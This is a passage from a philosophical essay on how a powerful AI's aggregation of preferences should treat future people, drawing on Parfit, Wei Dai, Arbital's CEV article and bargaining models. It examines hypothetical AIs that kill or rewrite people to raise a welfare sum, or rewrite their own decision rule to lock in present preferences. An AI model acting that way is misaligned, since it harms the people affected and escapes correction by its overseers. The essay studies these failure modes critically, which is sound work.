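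McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* that Singer faces a problem either way. If frustrated preferences always take priority over independent value, then it is wrong to have children, since every child will have some unsatisfied preferences. If they don't always take priority, then enough new lives can outweigh killing someone who wants to live.

McMahan also objects to treating desires as debits in a ledger. Bernard Williams distinguished desires that matter only if we are going to be alive anyway, such as the desire for a drink, from desires that give us a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. If fulfilling the second kind only cancelled a debit, getting what we want could never make our lives good. Thirst is an unusually favourable example for Singer, because few people would choose to be thirsty but many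 are glad to have ambitions.

Singer's independent value gives the ten some protection. People who want only a warm room may have no friendships and know very little, so their lives might add nothing to the total, however satisfied they are. The AI could then raise the total only by replacing the ten with people whose lives were rich in ways we recognise. But this protection depends on our own view of which lives are valuable. If pleasure is enough to make a life valuable, a planner could make the lives in warm rooms add to the total by giving those people plenty of pleasure.

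### What people want to want

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit first considers the theory that satisfying any of a person's desires makes their life go better. Suppose I meet a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and I strongly want her to recover. She later does, but we never meet again and I never find out. On this theory her recovery makes my life go better, which Parfit finds implausible.

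In Parfit's better-known example, someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The drug is neither pleasant nor painful, and you will have all you need for the rest of your life. If we add up satisfied desires, the injection does you a great deal of good, since it gives you a strong desire that you can fulfil every day. Most people would refuse it. Parfit suggests counting only global preferences, which concern your life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this view the injection makes your life worse.

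This stops the AI from rewriting the ten. They would rather keep their present aims than be content with anything, so we judge the change by those aims, and it scores 20 instead of 100. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* makes a similar point with a pill that would lead a happy person to abandon their goals, career and loved ones but have greater well-being over their lifetime. If they would rather not take it, taking it could be worse for them.

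An AI able to rewrite people's aims could probably also rewrite their global preferences (their preferences about which preferences to have), so that they were glad of the change. Voorhoeve (2006), in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that the idea of welfare as satisfied preferences faces a problem because people care which preferences they have and can change their minds about which are good to have. Relying on the global preferences people had before the change would count some people's later approval of interracial marriage against their welfare, because in 1958 they would have hated the thought of ever approving of it.

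Global preferences also don't protect the ten from replacement. New people have no earlier preferences for the AI to violate, so killing the ten and creating a hundred people still scores 970. We could add a rule that it is bad to create people who want only a warm room, however satisfied they are. But someone would then have to judge that some preferences are better to have than others, without asking the people concerned.

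Combining two repairs works better for the ten than any single repair. If we respect their global preferences and count only necessary people, leaving them as they are scores 60, rewriting them scores 20 and killing them scores −30. If we respect their global preferences and count only frustration, the same three options score −40, −80 and −130. Leaving them as they are is best either way. But the first combination omits nearly all future people, and the second still can't rank any world above an empty one.

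### A penalty for killing

A designer might subtract a penalty for each person the AI kills. If the penalty is 50 units, the total penalty for killing the ten is 500. That is enough to stop the AI from replacing them with ten people but not with a hundred. In general, if the penalty is *K* units, replacing the ten scores higher than leaving them alone once the AI can create more than *K* + 9 people who want only a warm room. With a penalty of a million units per killing, it would need just over a million new people, which an AI that could run minds on computers might easily create.

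An absolute ban would protect the ten from being killed for any number of new people. McMahan prefers to protect people with constraints on what anyone may do, rather than with terms in a sum. He concludes that he can't accept any form of utilitarianism, because all its plausible versions let large enough numbers justify killing a person. But he doesn't think the constraint against killing is absolute, so replacing a person might be permissible in extreme conditions. He thinks it may be enough if such conditions never arise in practice. It is reasonable to expect that they won't arise for parents and governments, who can create only a few people at a time and can't design them, but less reasonable to expect this for an AI that could create billions.

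Even an absolute ban on killing protects only people who are already alive. The AI could discourage the ten from having children, wait for them to die of old age, and then fill the world with people who want warm rooms. It could also rewrite the ten's preferences, which kills nobody and still scores 100.

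## Counting only people alive now

An AI that can decide who exists may get the highest sum by replacing us with people who are easier to please. One way to prevent this is to leave people out of the sum until they exist, which also means the AI doesn't have to guess what people in 2300 will want. But "people alive now" can mean whoever is alive each time the AI makes a decision, or everyone alive on one particular date.

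### A list that changes

In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai considers the changing list as a solution to replacement and finds that it is unstable. Suppose an AI manages a mountain valley where ten people are alive today. Each of them gives a rating of 10 to a history in which the valley stays pasture permanently, and 6 to one in which it becomes forest after thirty years. In thirty years, the ten will still be alive and twelve more people will have been born, each of whom will rate the pasture history 4 and the forest history 9.

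| | Pasture for good | Forest after thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people alive today | 100 | 60 |
| Twelve people born later | 48 | 108 |
| All twenty-two | 148 | 168 |

Today the AI counts only the ten, so it prefers pasture by 40 units. In thirty years it will count all twenty-two and prefer forest by 20. If it can foresee this, it will expect its later decision to lose 40 units by today's count. It can avoid the loss by rewriting its rule now so that it counts only the ten from then on. Dai concludes that an AI that can reflect on and modify itself should do this immediately.

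After the change the AI is consistent, but the preferences of ten people permanently decide what happens to the valley. If a later generation wants a lake, the AI will ignore its wishes. The ten have this power only because somebody happened to switch the AI on this year. If that had happened thirty years later, the AI would have fixed a list of twenty-two people and let the forest grow. Dai asks whether the whole future should depend on "those who happen to be alive at some arbitrary point in time", and presumes that few utilitarians would want this.

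Mitchell Porter, a commenter on the post, objected that only a badly programmed AI would make the switch. The old and new rules are different functions, since in thirty years one would count twenty-two people and the other ten. The same future can therefore have different values under each, and "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time.

Porter is right that someone could build an AI that keeps its rule. It might judge what happens in each period by the wishes of the people alive then. The two histories differ only after thirty years, when all twenty-two people are alive. With the forest, the ten then lose 40 units and the twelve gain 60, so this AI would prefer the forest from the start and have no reason to rewrite its rule. But it would be counting the twelve before they were born, which is direct inclusion again and gives the AI a reason to fill later periods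 with people who are easy to please.

Dai's AI judges whole histories, including the distant future, by the preferences of people who exist when it decides. The only people who exist today are the ten, and their preferences are unambiguous. Porter describes a different AI and does not identify a mistake in the argument about Dai's.

Another commenter, Stuart Armstrong, proposed that the AI judge each decision by people's preferences at the time and ignore any effect on the preferences themselves. It would decide whether to industrialise a tribe based on what the tribe wants now. If it went ahead, it would base later decisions on what the tribe wanted by then. Justin Shovelain asked what would stop the AI from immediately changing itself to care only about the present preferences. Armstrong conceded that his proposal didn't work as he had hoped.

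Preventing the AI from editing its rule wouldn't be enough, because it could still give the valley to a trust whose deed forbids trees. Its makers could also stop it from considering its later decisions, but then it would plan badly. It might pay for stone walls to keep the sheep in, then pay again to remove them when the list changed. This is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice in a series seems to serve one's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly.

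Human generations have a similar problem when they cannot bind their successors. Ekeland, Karp and Sumaila (2014), in *Equilibrium resource management with altruistic overlapping generations*, model a fishery in which the present generation may discount later generations' utility at a different rate from its own. This makes its plans inconsistent over time, so it has to allow for what its successors will do. In their model, the amount of fishing doesn't depend on how much the living care about the unborn, as long as they care at all. That may not be true of other resources. An AI that could fix its list permanently wouldn't have to allow for its successors, so how much the people on the list cared about later generations would matter much more.

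### A list fixed for good

If the list consists of everyone alive on a certain date, similar people can receive very different treatment. If one sister is born the day before that date and the other the day after, only the elder is ever counted.

Replacing the cut-off with a gradual discount doesn't solve this. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) argues that discounting future utility also discriminates against young people who are already alive, because generations overlap. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a daughter born when her mother is 25 has slightly less than half her mother's weight. Someone who wants to favour the living over the unborn would not usually want to favour mothers over daughters too.

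If the list of people who count is fixed today, nearly everyone on it will be dead by 2200. The AI would still follow their wishes then, and would consider the people living in the valley only as far as those on the list had cared about them. This would defeat the rule's purpose, which was to serve the living.

Even if the list of people is fixed, what they want can change. One commenter on Dai's post thought that changes within a single person were a worse problem than differences between generations. A friend of hers who had been addicted to heroin remembered knowing that he was slowly killing himself and not caring as long as he had the drug. An AI that follows whatever people on the list come to want can benefit from changing their wants, while one that follows what they wanted when the list closed ignores any later change of mind. CEV is meant to avoid both problems by following what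 people would want on reflection, which lets them correct themselves without letting the AI choose their values.

Some commenters saw nothing wrong with a fixed list. One answered "Yes" to Dai's question about the arbitrary point in time. He thought the rule could at least work without a catastrophic or absurd result, and that later people would be lucky if the living cared about them. If the ten want later inhabitants to decide what happens to the valley, the AI will let those inhabitants decide.

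### Whether concern for descendants is enough

The best defence of counting only the living comes from a commenter called Kutta, who argued that present people already care deeply about future people, so anything we ought to consider about later generations is already part of what present people would want on reflection. On this view, adding another group's preferences would be as arbitrary as adding those of an AI that wanted only paperclips.

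We can write this as a formula. Let P be the total utility that living people get from everything except their concern for later people, and let F be the total utility of later people. Suppose there are *n* living people and each gives a later person's utility a weight of *c*. The indirect sum is then

P + ncF

If we give later people terms of their own and leave everyone's concern in place, the sum becomes

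P + (1 + nc)F

If there are 8 billion living people and *c* is one in 8 billion, then *nc* is 1. The indirect sum then counts later people as fully as living ones, and the direct sum counts them twice. A utilitarian can avoid this double counting by removing people's concern for others before adding, which gives P + F. When *nc* is 1, that sum is the same as the indirect one, so including later people directly only repeats what the living want. When *nc* is 0.1, it overrides what the living want by giving later people ten times the weight the living would have given them.

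A utilitarian can accept that giving future people their own terms may override what present people want, and reply that the sum is meant to override people who care too little about others. The argument for counting only present people would also apply within the present generation. Alice cares about Bob to some extent, so giving Bob his own term either repeats what she wants or overrides it. By the same reasoning, Alice should want an AI that counts only her preferences.

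Some commenters accepted this conclusion about themselves. The one who had answered "Yes" said that the universe should be made to satisfy his own preferences, and that altruism and cooperation followed from that. Another asked why it should satisfy his preferences rather than anyone else's. A third wanted the AI to serve only him, but thought that including others was sensible cooperation because it made the project more likely to succeed. He thought the designers should average over everyone they could easily trade with, and that people alive at the time were the easiest to trade with.

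The need for cooperation gives a reason to count living strangers but not the unborn. That reason does not depend on whether the living already care enough about their descendants.

### Why stop at existing humans?

Arbital's article on CEV gives a fuller defence of basing the proposal on existing humans. It considers whether to include other mammals, all intelligent life elsewhere, and the dead. It doesn't discuss the unborn separately, but several of its reasons apply to them.

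One reason to count only people alive now is that wrongly leaving a group out is easier to correct than wrongly including it. If animals' wishes ought to count, living people would realize this on reflection, and an AI that follows their extrapolated volitions, meaning what they would want on reflection, could then add the animals. If the designers add animals at the start and are wrong, the mistake may be permanent. Wrongly including the unborn seems even harder to correct because there may be so many of them. Eight billion living people could agree to share their influence with 80 billion later ones, but once the 80 billion had equal weight, they could block any attempt to take it away.

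However, an omission gets corrected only if the living would change their minds. Arbital's article replies that if we wouldn't decide to include animals even after full reflection, then including them wasn't right. This follows from Yudkowsky's view that what is right, for a given speaker, is what that speaker's extrapolated volition favours. Someone judging from Sidgwick's universal point of view can answer that all the living might reflect carefully and still be unfair to future people.

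Arbital's article also warns that unfamiliar minds could have alarming wishes. We might care about animals' welfare and still regret following their extrapolated volitions, which could favor a world where they ruled over other animals and made them suffer. Intelligent beings elsewhere might have desires as alien to us as a parasitic wasp's. This is a weak reason to exclude our grandchildren, who will learn many of their values from us. It is a stronger reason to exclude people living a hundred thousand years from now, but it doesn't justify ignoring their hunger or pain.

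The remaining reason is political. People who want to build a very powerful AI need others to support the project or at least not to fight over it, and "everyone now alive" is a simple group to agree on. Economists call such an option a Schelling point, meaning one that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Animals and distant aliens cannot withdraw their support. Neither can the dead, even though some of them contributed to the project and their wishes would probably be less strange than those of animals or aliens. If the designers leave out the physicist Leo Szilard, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", in the article's words. People in 2300 may well object to being left out, but too late to affect whether anyone builds the AI.

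But the article includes infants, uncontacted tribes and people whose frozen bodies doctors might one day revive, none of whom can support or oppose the project either. It says that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, and that these people "will actually be present" in the future that the AI shapes. People born next year will be present too, so if that is a reason to count a baby, it is also a reason to count the baby's future brother. The article could still exclude the brother to keep the boundary simple, but that would be a matter of convenience.

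Robin Hanson asked in a comment on Dai's post why an AI should consider anyone other than its builders, except to the extent that the builders care about them. Arbital's article raises the same worry and admits that two of its reasons for excluding animals could also justify excluding most of humanity. The first is that the builders might be wrong to include everyone, and if including everyone were right, their own extrapolated volitions would do so anyway. The second is that other people's volitions might contain "some spectacular horror". So only the need for agreement explains why the list should include all living humans and not just the builders.

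A commenter on the article doubted that people would agree on this list. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes the AI could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis would include every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would include future generations. The commenter didn't think any of these was obvious enough to end the argument. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural approach might be to give each person just enough influence that they don't oppose the project. Equal weights would instead take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

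Some defenders of CEV answer that membership depends on whose cooperation the builders need, not on whose interests matter. Animals or descendants can still benefit because members care about them. These defenders add that if vegans insist on including animals and others insist on their ancestors or their god, nobody will agree on anything and the powerful will get their way. This is a good practical argument for a short and simple list of members. But it would also justify excluding any group too weak to cause trouble, so it cannot show that excluding the unborn is fair.

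Arbital's article describes a case in which nine out of ten people would, even on reflection, be happy to create artificial people and keep them as slaves, and would gain enough from this to outweigh even strong objections from the rest. The victims don't exist when the designers list the people to count, so they have no say in whether they are created or how their owners treat them. The article would let the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors reject the result, so the victims would have to rely on the contributors caring about them.

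### Who decides who counts

Baum argues that a process for combining people's values cannot settle whose values go into it. Designers who hope to "let the AI figure it out" still choose whom to include at the start, and those people will decide whether to include anyone else. Similarly, women in the United States and other countries first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Arbital's article argues that starting with existing humans leaves more room to correct mistakes, though it doesn't deny that designers must choose whom to list. Women's suffrage partly supports this argument, since the men who could already vote did eventually extend the vote to women. But women had campaigned for decades, and they could publish, march and argue with the men they lived with. The unborn can do none of this, so any correction depends on living people noticing the omission and caring about it.

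If an AI counts only people alive now, their preferences may also determine whether anyone different from them ever exists. Baum cites a survey in which most Americans opposed various technologies for enhancing human abilities. If existing humans wanted to stay as they were, the AI might never create enhanced people, or "posthumans". Baum suggests that giving posthumans standing would let the AI balance their wish to exist against humans' wish to remain human. But this would count the wishes of people who may never exist, which is what gave the AI a reason to replace us. One of Dai's commenters added that humans might not want to create minds with different preferences if doing so obliged them to value those preferences.

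Baum also points out that no survey or brain scan can reveal what future people want, so somebody would have to speak for them. A defender of indirect inclusion can reply that present people would be deciding either way. But a person whose job is to speak for people in 2300 has to ask what would suit them, while a voter may ask only what he wants himself, so the two could reach different conclusions from the same information.

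The economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only its present citizens' preferences. This would exclude later people on democratic grounds. Robinson (1990) explains in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that Marglin was opposing Arthur Pigou, a leading economist of the early twentieth century. Pigou thought that people's preference for present enjoyment was "wholly irrational", and he considered the government a trustee for unborn generations as well as for present citizens, with a duty to protect natural resources from reckless use. In 1963 Marglin rejected this view as "authoritarian".

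Pigou's view was the traditional one among utilitarians. Robinson traces it to David Hume and Jeremy Bentham, who thought that governments should counteract people's tendency to neglect the future. According to Robinson, economists moved away from this position in the 1930s and 1940s, when they began defining utility by people's wants instead of their needs. Many then concluded that a government should discount the future at whatever rate living citizens preferred.

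Marglin and Otto Eckstein, another economist, believed that people want public projects to give more weight to the future than their private decisions do. Marglin therefore did not think governments should simply copy how people save and spend, and his axiom lets future people count indirectly, through the preferences of people alive now. John Rawls denied that public decisions about saving deserve special respect. He thought these decisions are more open to question because the future generations they injure are absent, and argued that someone can oppose such a decision and still be a democrat.

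Marglin's axiom is more plausible for an ordinary government than for an AI with a fixed list of people to count. In a democracy the list changes over time, and the citizens of 2100 can elect a government that reflects their own preferences and reverse many of the policies we choose today. They would have no such power if an AI permanently followed the preferences of one year's citizens. Even someone who accepts the axiom therefore has a reason to oppose the fixed list.

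### How much people discount later lives

Indirect inclusion protects later generations only as far as living people care about them. Baum expects these generations to get little consideration, and cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. The studies found yearly discount rates ranging from minus 6 per cent, which gives later gains more weight than present ones, to infinity, which gives them none. The rates depended partly on what people were valuing and on how the researchers measured them.

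Not all of these discount rates apply to people who haven't been born yet. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes discounting your own future utility from discounting the utility of other people who will be alive later. Someone too impatient to save for retirement may still think it very wrong to poison people who will live in 2300.

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney asked more directly about other people's lives. They surveyed about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. A typical question offered a choice between two pollution programmes with the same cost, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving 200 lives 25 years later. By varying the numbers and dates, they estimated how many later lives people considered equal to one life today. The median answer was about six for lives saved in 25 years and 45 for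 lives saved in a century.

Forty-seven per cent of respondents preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in a hundred years. But about a tenth chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives, some because they felt responsible for future generations.

Over periods of 25 years or more, people with young children discounted later lives more heavily than other people did, which counts against the expectation that parents will protect distant descendants. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children during childhood. This concern is understandable, but it does little for anyone born a century from now.

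The answers may also depend heavily on the question. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring intergenerational time preference*, asked 401 people different versions of such questions and got widely varying results. Many versions showed no preference for present generations over future ones. He explains that a question can lead people to consider factors such as uncertainty or to overlook them. An AI that learned from surveys how much living people care about future people could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the questions' wording.

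Together these studies make it risky to rely on present people's stated preferences, but they don't show that people consistently value later lives less. The surveys also asked about deaths, and people could care even less about later people's preferences than about their lives. Someone who would save a stranger in 2100 from cancer might not care at all whether that stranger's religion prevailed.

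### Whether reflection would remove the bias

CEV follows what people would want if they were better informed, rather than their stated preferences, so a supporter can hope it would reflect more concern for later generations. One commenter on Dai's post called people's short-sightedness bad news for indirect inclusion, but thought it would matter less if the AI served the people we want to be.

The reasons people gave for their choices suggest that this would help with some of the bias. In a Washington survey by Cropper and colleagues, 31 per cent of those who always chose to save lives now said that technological progress would provide ways to save people later, and another 15 per cent said that the future was uncertain. Both are beliefs about the world, which people might revise if they knew more. The question specified how many lives each programme would save, so some respondents probably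 didn't accept its terms, and they may have doubted the forecast rather than valued future people less.

A further 32 per cent said one should live day by day, and about 6 per cent said the life they saved might be their own or a relative's. These people may not be making a factual mistake. Robinson similarly distinguishes two weaknesses in relying on citizens' attitudes to the future. The first is that people may reason poorly about distant events, though debate and reflection can improve their reasoning. The second is that even people who reasoned perfectly would have less reason to care about harms to later generations than about harms to themselves. Robinson thinks this second weakness calls for principles of justice between generations.

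Hume thought that we feel less sympathy for people who are remote from us, but that we should ignore such differences in our calm judgements. Many philosophers who have considered the question agree that a person's date of birth doesn't affect how much their happiness matters. Mogensen has also considered it carefully, but defends partiality towards nearer generations. Experts also disagree about discounting. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, says that after decades of debate "we remain no closer to a definitive answer" about how to value future people.

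Reflection could even turn people against later generations. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that having children is wrong and that humanity should therefore die out. Few people agree with him, but if most living people came to agree after reflection, an AI that followed only their views would have a reason to prevent later generations from existing.

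In the forest example, the 80 billion later people prefer medical research by a total of 16 billion units. Suppose they all live a century from now, and people alive today give those later preferences one forty-fifth of the weight they give their own, as the median answer about saving lives might suggest. The 16 billion units then count as about 0.36 billion, far less than the 8 billion units for keeping the forests. The research would outweigh the forests only if reflection raised that weight above one half. Correcting people's beliefs about technology might raise it somewhat, but someone who knowingly favoured their own generation could keep it below one half without being wrong about any facts.

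## Partial weights, vetoes and bargains

Several proposals fall between counting future people equally and relying on the living to care about them. We can test each with the two-group model, using 99 future people for every present person and an overlap of either 0 (indifference) or −0.5 (opposition). Unused resources are worth nothing to anyone. Counting everyone equally gives each future person 1 unit and each present person 0 or −0.5, depending on the overlap. Counting only present people gives each of them 1 unit and each future person 0 or −0.5.

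### A fixed share for the future

The simplest compromise reserves a fixed fraction of the resources for future people's aims. If the fraction is one half, everyone in both groups gets 0.5 units when the overlap is 0 and 0.25 when it is −0.5, however many future people there are.

The cap has to apply to resources, not to weights in the sum. Suppose a planner gives future people as a group 51 per cent of the weight and present people 49 per cent. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the sum is highest when everything goes to future people's aims, or nothing does if the percentages are swapped. Capped weights lead to a compromise only if extra resources matter less and less to each group, as they do when utilities are logarithmic.

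How well a share of the resources protects people depends on the overlap. If future people's aims get nine tenths of the resources, each present person has 0.1 units when the overlap is 0, but −0.35 when it is −0.5, which is worse than if nobody had used the resources. When the overlap is −0.5, both groups end up above zero only if each controls more than a third of the resources.

A planner could instead guarantee each person a minimum result. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive ways of aligning AI systems that maximise utilitarian welfare within set limits on harm to individuals or groups. They illustrate these with people's actual preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot responses and trolley problems. In the two-group model, suppose every present person must get at least 0.2 units.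 Meeting that guarantee takes 20 per cent of the resources when the overlap is 0 and about 47 per cent when it is −0.5, so the share devoted to present people's aims rises with the conflict, unlike a fixed fraction.

A guarantee of this kind is fairly practical for present people, because they can tell us what harms them. We would have to guess what would harm people in 2300. We could safely guess that poisoned water would, but not whether the loss of a religion would.

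A fixed share costs a utilitarian a good deal. When the overlap is 0, dividing the resources equally yields 50 units for every present person, compared with 99 if future people's aims get everything. It also gives each present person 99 times as much influence as each future person, and nothing in the model tells us why the share should be a half and not a tenth. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing who has standing and how to combine their views is already a moral decision, so leaving a dispute to a procedure only moves the moral question somewhere less visible. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Baum who wrote *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*.)

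The rule also does little to protect distant generations if each generation reapplies it. If every generation spends half of what it inherits and saves the rest, the tenth spends about a thousandth of the original stock.

### Warnings without commands

In his 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky proposed that remote or unpredictable wishes should be able to prevent an act much more easily than they can require one. He used three measures, each of which weakens a wish for an act faster than a wish against it. Spread is unpredictability. Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.

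Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not be a reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but was probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes that exist. An expected sum would also give us a very strong reason to make more. The case for departing from the sum is that nobody can check a prediction they don't understand, and a mistaken decision to keep the cheesecakes is easy to reverse.

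He was writing about later versions of people now alive. The wishes of people born long after us are at least as remote, so we can extend the rule to them. In a strict version, future people's objections count in full and their requests don't count at all. If the overlap is 0, future people have no objection to our projects as such, so present people get all the resources and future people get 0. If the overlap is −0.5, future people's combined objection counts for 49.5 units for each unit a present person would gain, so our projects stop. Future people's requests for their own projects still don't count, so the resources go unused and everyone gets 0, although an even split would have given everyone 0.25.

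A milder version might count future people's requests at 1 per cent of their strength, but a fixed discount only raises the number of people needed to outvote us. If future people outnumber us by 100,000 to 1, their requests still outweigh ours by 1,000 to 1.

It is also hard to say what counts as a warning, because someone who wants our oil can phrase that as an objection to our burning it. Yudkowsky partly deals with this by requiring less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. An objection to one dam on a river rules out very little, but an objection to every use of the river except one's own is effectively a command. The hostile aliens' wish that we not exist would also fail, because it rules out every future with people in it.

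This rule works well for forests and minority languages, which later people might value and could not easily restore. It does little for anyone who needs us to build something. In the forest example, the 80 billion people who would prefer medical research could not use the rule to ask for it.

By the time he published the essay, Yudkowsky no longer wanted to build the rule firmly into the AI's starting procedure, though he still thought people might like to live under something similar. If saying no is much easier than saying yes, people may never agree to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

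### Joining on arrival

A third approach counts people once they exist and postpones irreversible choices until then. Nobody has to forecast what people in 2300 will want, because they will be able to say. Yudkowsky suggested something similar for animals. An AI's programmers would start with the billions of humans alive today, and a majority of those humans' extrapolated volitions could later extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He rejected giving each person a separate AI that served only them, partly because humanity could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one but not back.

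In Wei Dai's example, an AI that counts a changing list of people would immediately rewrite its rule to favour those already on the list. So the makers of an AI that adds people as they arrive would have to stop current members from binding later ones.

Taken literally, the ban on irreversible choices is too strict. Burning a barrel of oil is irreversible, so present people could burn none. The same would be true of every later generation, so nobody would ever use the oil. The rule therefore has to let people use some resources before later generations arrive.

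Suppose present people may spend a fifth of the resources and must leave the rest to future people, who will be the majority and will spend it on their own aims. If the overlap is 0, present people get 0.2 units each and future people get 0.8. If it is −0.5, present people get −0.2 and future people get 0.7. The result depends almost entirely on how much of the spending can wait. Some decisions can't wait, such as whether to pay the shepherds whose language will otherwise die out.

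The rule prevents one generation from ruling permanently, but it lets later majorities drop present people's long-term aims. It also gives people a reason to control who arrives. A commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* proposed that the AI should never be responsible for creating new agents, and that all existing moral agents should share that task. This would stop the AI from filling the world with people who want only a warm room, but Dr Evil could still copy himself and a sect could still have large families. The existing members could vote on each newcomer, but they could then keep out anyone who might disagree with them.

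### Weight from bargaining

Robin Hanson's view of morality as a deal appeared earlier as an argument for including everyone, but people included in a deal may still get little from it. In *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, Hanson describes policy discussions as people trying to get what they want with the help of shared advisers. Good advisers point everyone towards the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. People then negotiate which of those outcomes to choose. Econlib (2012), an economics site, summarises the approach as taking people as they are and helping them "hammer out mutually beneficial deals".

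In his comments on Dai's post, Hanson said that the best deals closely resemble maximising an average of the utilities of everyone affected, with each person's utility weighted by what they, or those who care about them, can offer. He accepted that deals can be lopsided and that people with little to offer may not get much.

In the two-group model, future people have nothing to offer present people, and the overlap already includes any concern present people have for them. Present people therefore keep all the resources and get 1 unit each, while future people get 0 or −0.5. The outcome is the same if the sum leaves future people out.

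Future people might have something to offer after all. A commenter on *against discount rates* suggested a deal in which we invest for later people and they agree to remember and revere us. Suppose being revered is worth 0.1 units to each present person. If the overlap is 0, present people would give up at most a tenth of the resources for it. If the overlap is −0.5, those resources would also go to projects they dislike, so they would give up at most about 7 per cent, and each future person would rise only from −0.5 to −0.4. Later people would also receive the investment before they had to revere anyone, so they could break the deal. The commenter pointed out that we mostly don't honour our own dead today, though we could.

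If future people get weight because present people care about them, that weight may shrink as their values diverge from ours. In a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson imagined a family that has run a grocery for ten generations and is tempted to disown children who would rather write software. Most of us would forgive the children, but he thinks that at some point we would no longer embrace our descendants. Many readers of *The Age of Em*, his book about descendants very unlike us, said they would rather everything ended.

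Bargaining works better between groups that could each win without a deal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Both are racing to build the first AI able to take over the future, and each has an even chance of winning. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each. If both sides would value a deal to keep most of the ecosystems and relieve the worst suffering at 70, both should take it. People in 2300 can't enter the race, so neither side needs to offer them anything.

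Several of Dai's commenters objected that weighting people by what they could offer or threaten was about power, not ethics. One said he ignored chickens' preferences because they could offer him little besides their flesh and could not seriously threaten him. He thought this kind of weighting sounded more like "might-is-right" than utilitarianism. Another argued that once an AI ruled everything, nobody else would have anything to offer, so every past, present and possible creature should count the same. Dai took Hanson's answer to be that people would get weight for helping to create the AI, and others would get weight if those helpers cared about them.

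Hanson avoids the charge because he doesn't present dealism as a theory of morality. Preference utilitarians claim that it is right to give everyone more of what they want, whereas Hanson claims only that people want advice that gets them more of what they want. He distinguishes dealism in the same way from contractarianism, the theory that moral rules get their authority from agreement. This is a fair defence, but it means that a utilitarian can't use dealism to judge which outcome is better. Dealism can help an AI's builders find terms that other powerful people will accept, but those terms may do nothing for the unborn.

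### A parliament of delegates

The unborn have no bargaining power, but a designer could give them some. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 that someone torn between several moral theories should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. Arbital's article on CEV later used the idea to settle disagreements between people. Although no lottery takes place, the delegates negotiate as if one would pick a single vote to decide the outcome, so even a small party has something to trade.

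Suppose everyone in the two-group model has one delegate. Present people then have a 1 per cent chance of winning the imagined lottery. If the overlap is 0, the delegates can do no better than divide the resources in that proportion, which gives present people 0.01 units each and future people 0.99. If the overlap is −0.5, the same division gives present people −0.485 and future people 0.985. If each group has half the seats, the results are the same as when each gets half the resources. Someone therefore still has to decide how many seats future people should have.

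Its advantage is that delegates can trade across issues. Suppose the two groups have equal seats and must decide what to do with a forest and a distant planet. Present people get 0.9 units from having their way on the forest and 0.1 on the planet, and the figures are reversed for future people. The lottery would give everyone 0.5 on average. If each group gives way on the issue it cares less about, everyone gets 0.9. Arbital gives the example of vegans, who could use much of their limited influence to protect animals and succeed because few other people would gain much from hurting animals.

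The delegates for the unborn would need instructions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on combining people's preferences in AI systems, describes the aim as finding fair principles for including "the diversity of values people actually hold". People in 2300 hold no values yet, so their delegates would have to rely on a forecast. If each person had one delegate, whoever wrote the forecast would control 99 per cent of the seats. The designer could divide those seats among several forecasts by probability, as Bostrom's parliament does with moral theories, but then even unlikely preferences would have delegates.

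This matters because, as Thomas Cederborg shows in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), the imagined lottery gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. A commenter suggested a case with some cake and five people, one of whom is a sadist who enjoys spanking the others. Suppose cake is worth 1 unit to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −5. The lottery gives each of them a four in five chance of cake and a one in five chance of a spanking, which is worth 0.8 − 1, or −0.2. They would do better to let the sadist have all the cake in return for not spanking them.

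A much smaller minority can do the same if it can threaten something worse. Arbital carries a note that Yudkowsky added in 2023, in which 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For each of the other 99 per cent, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

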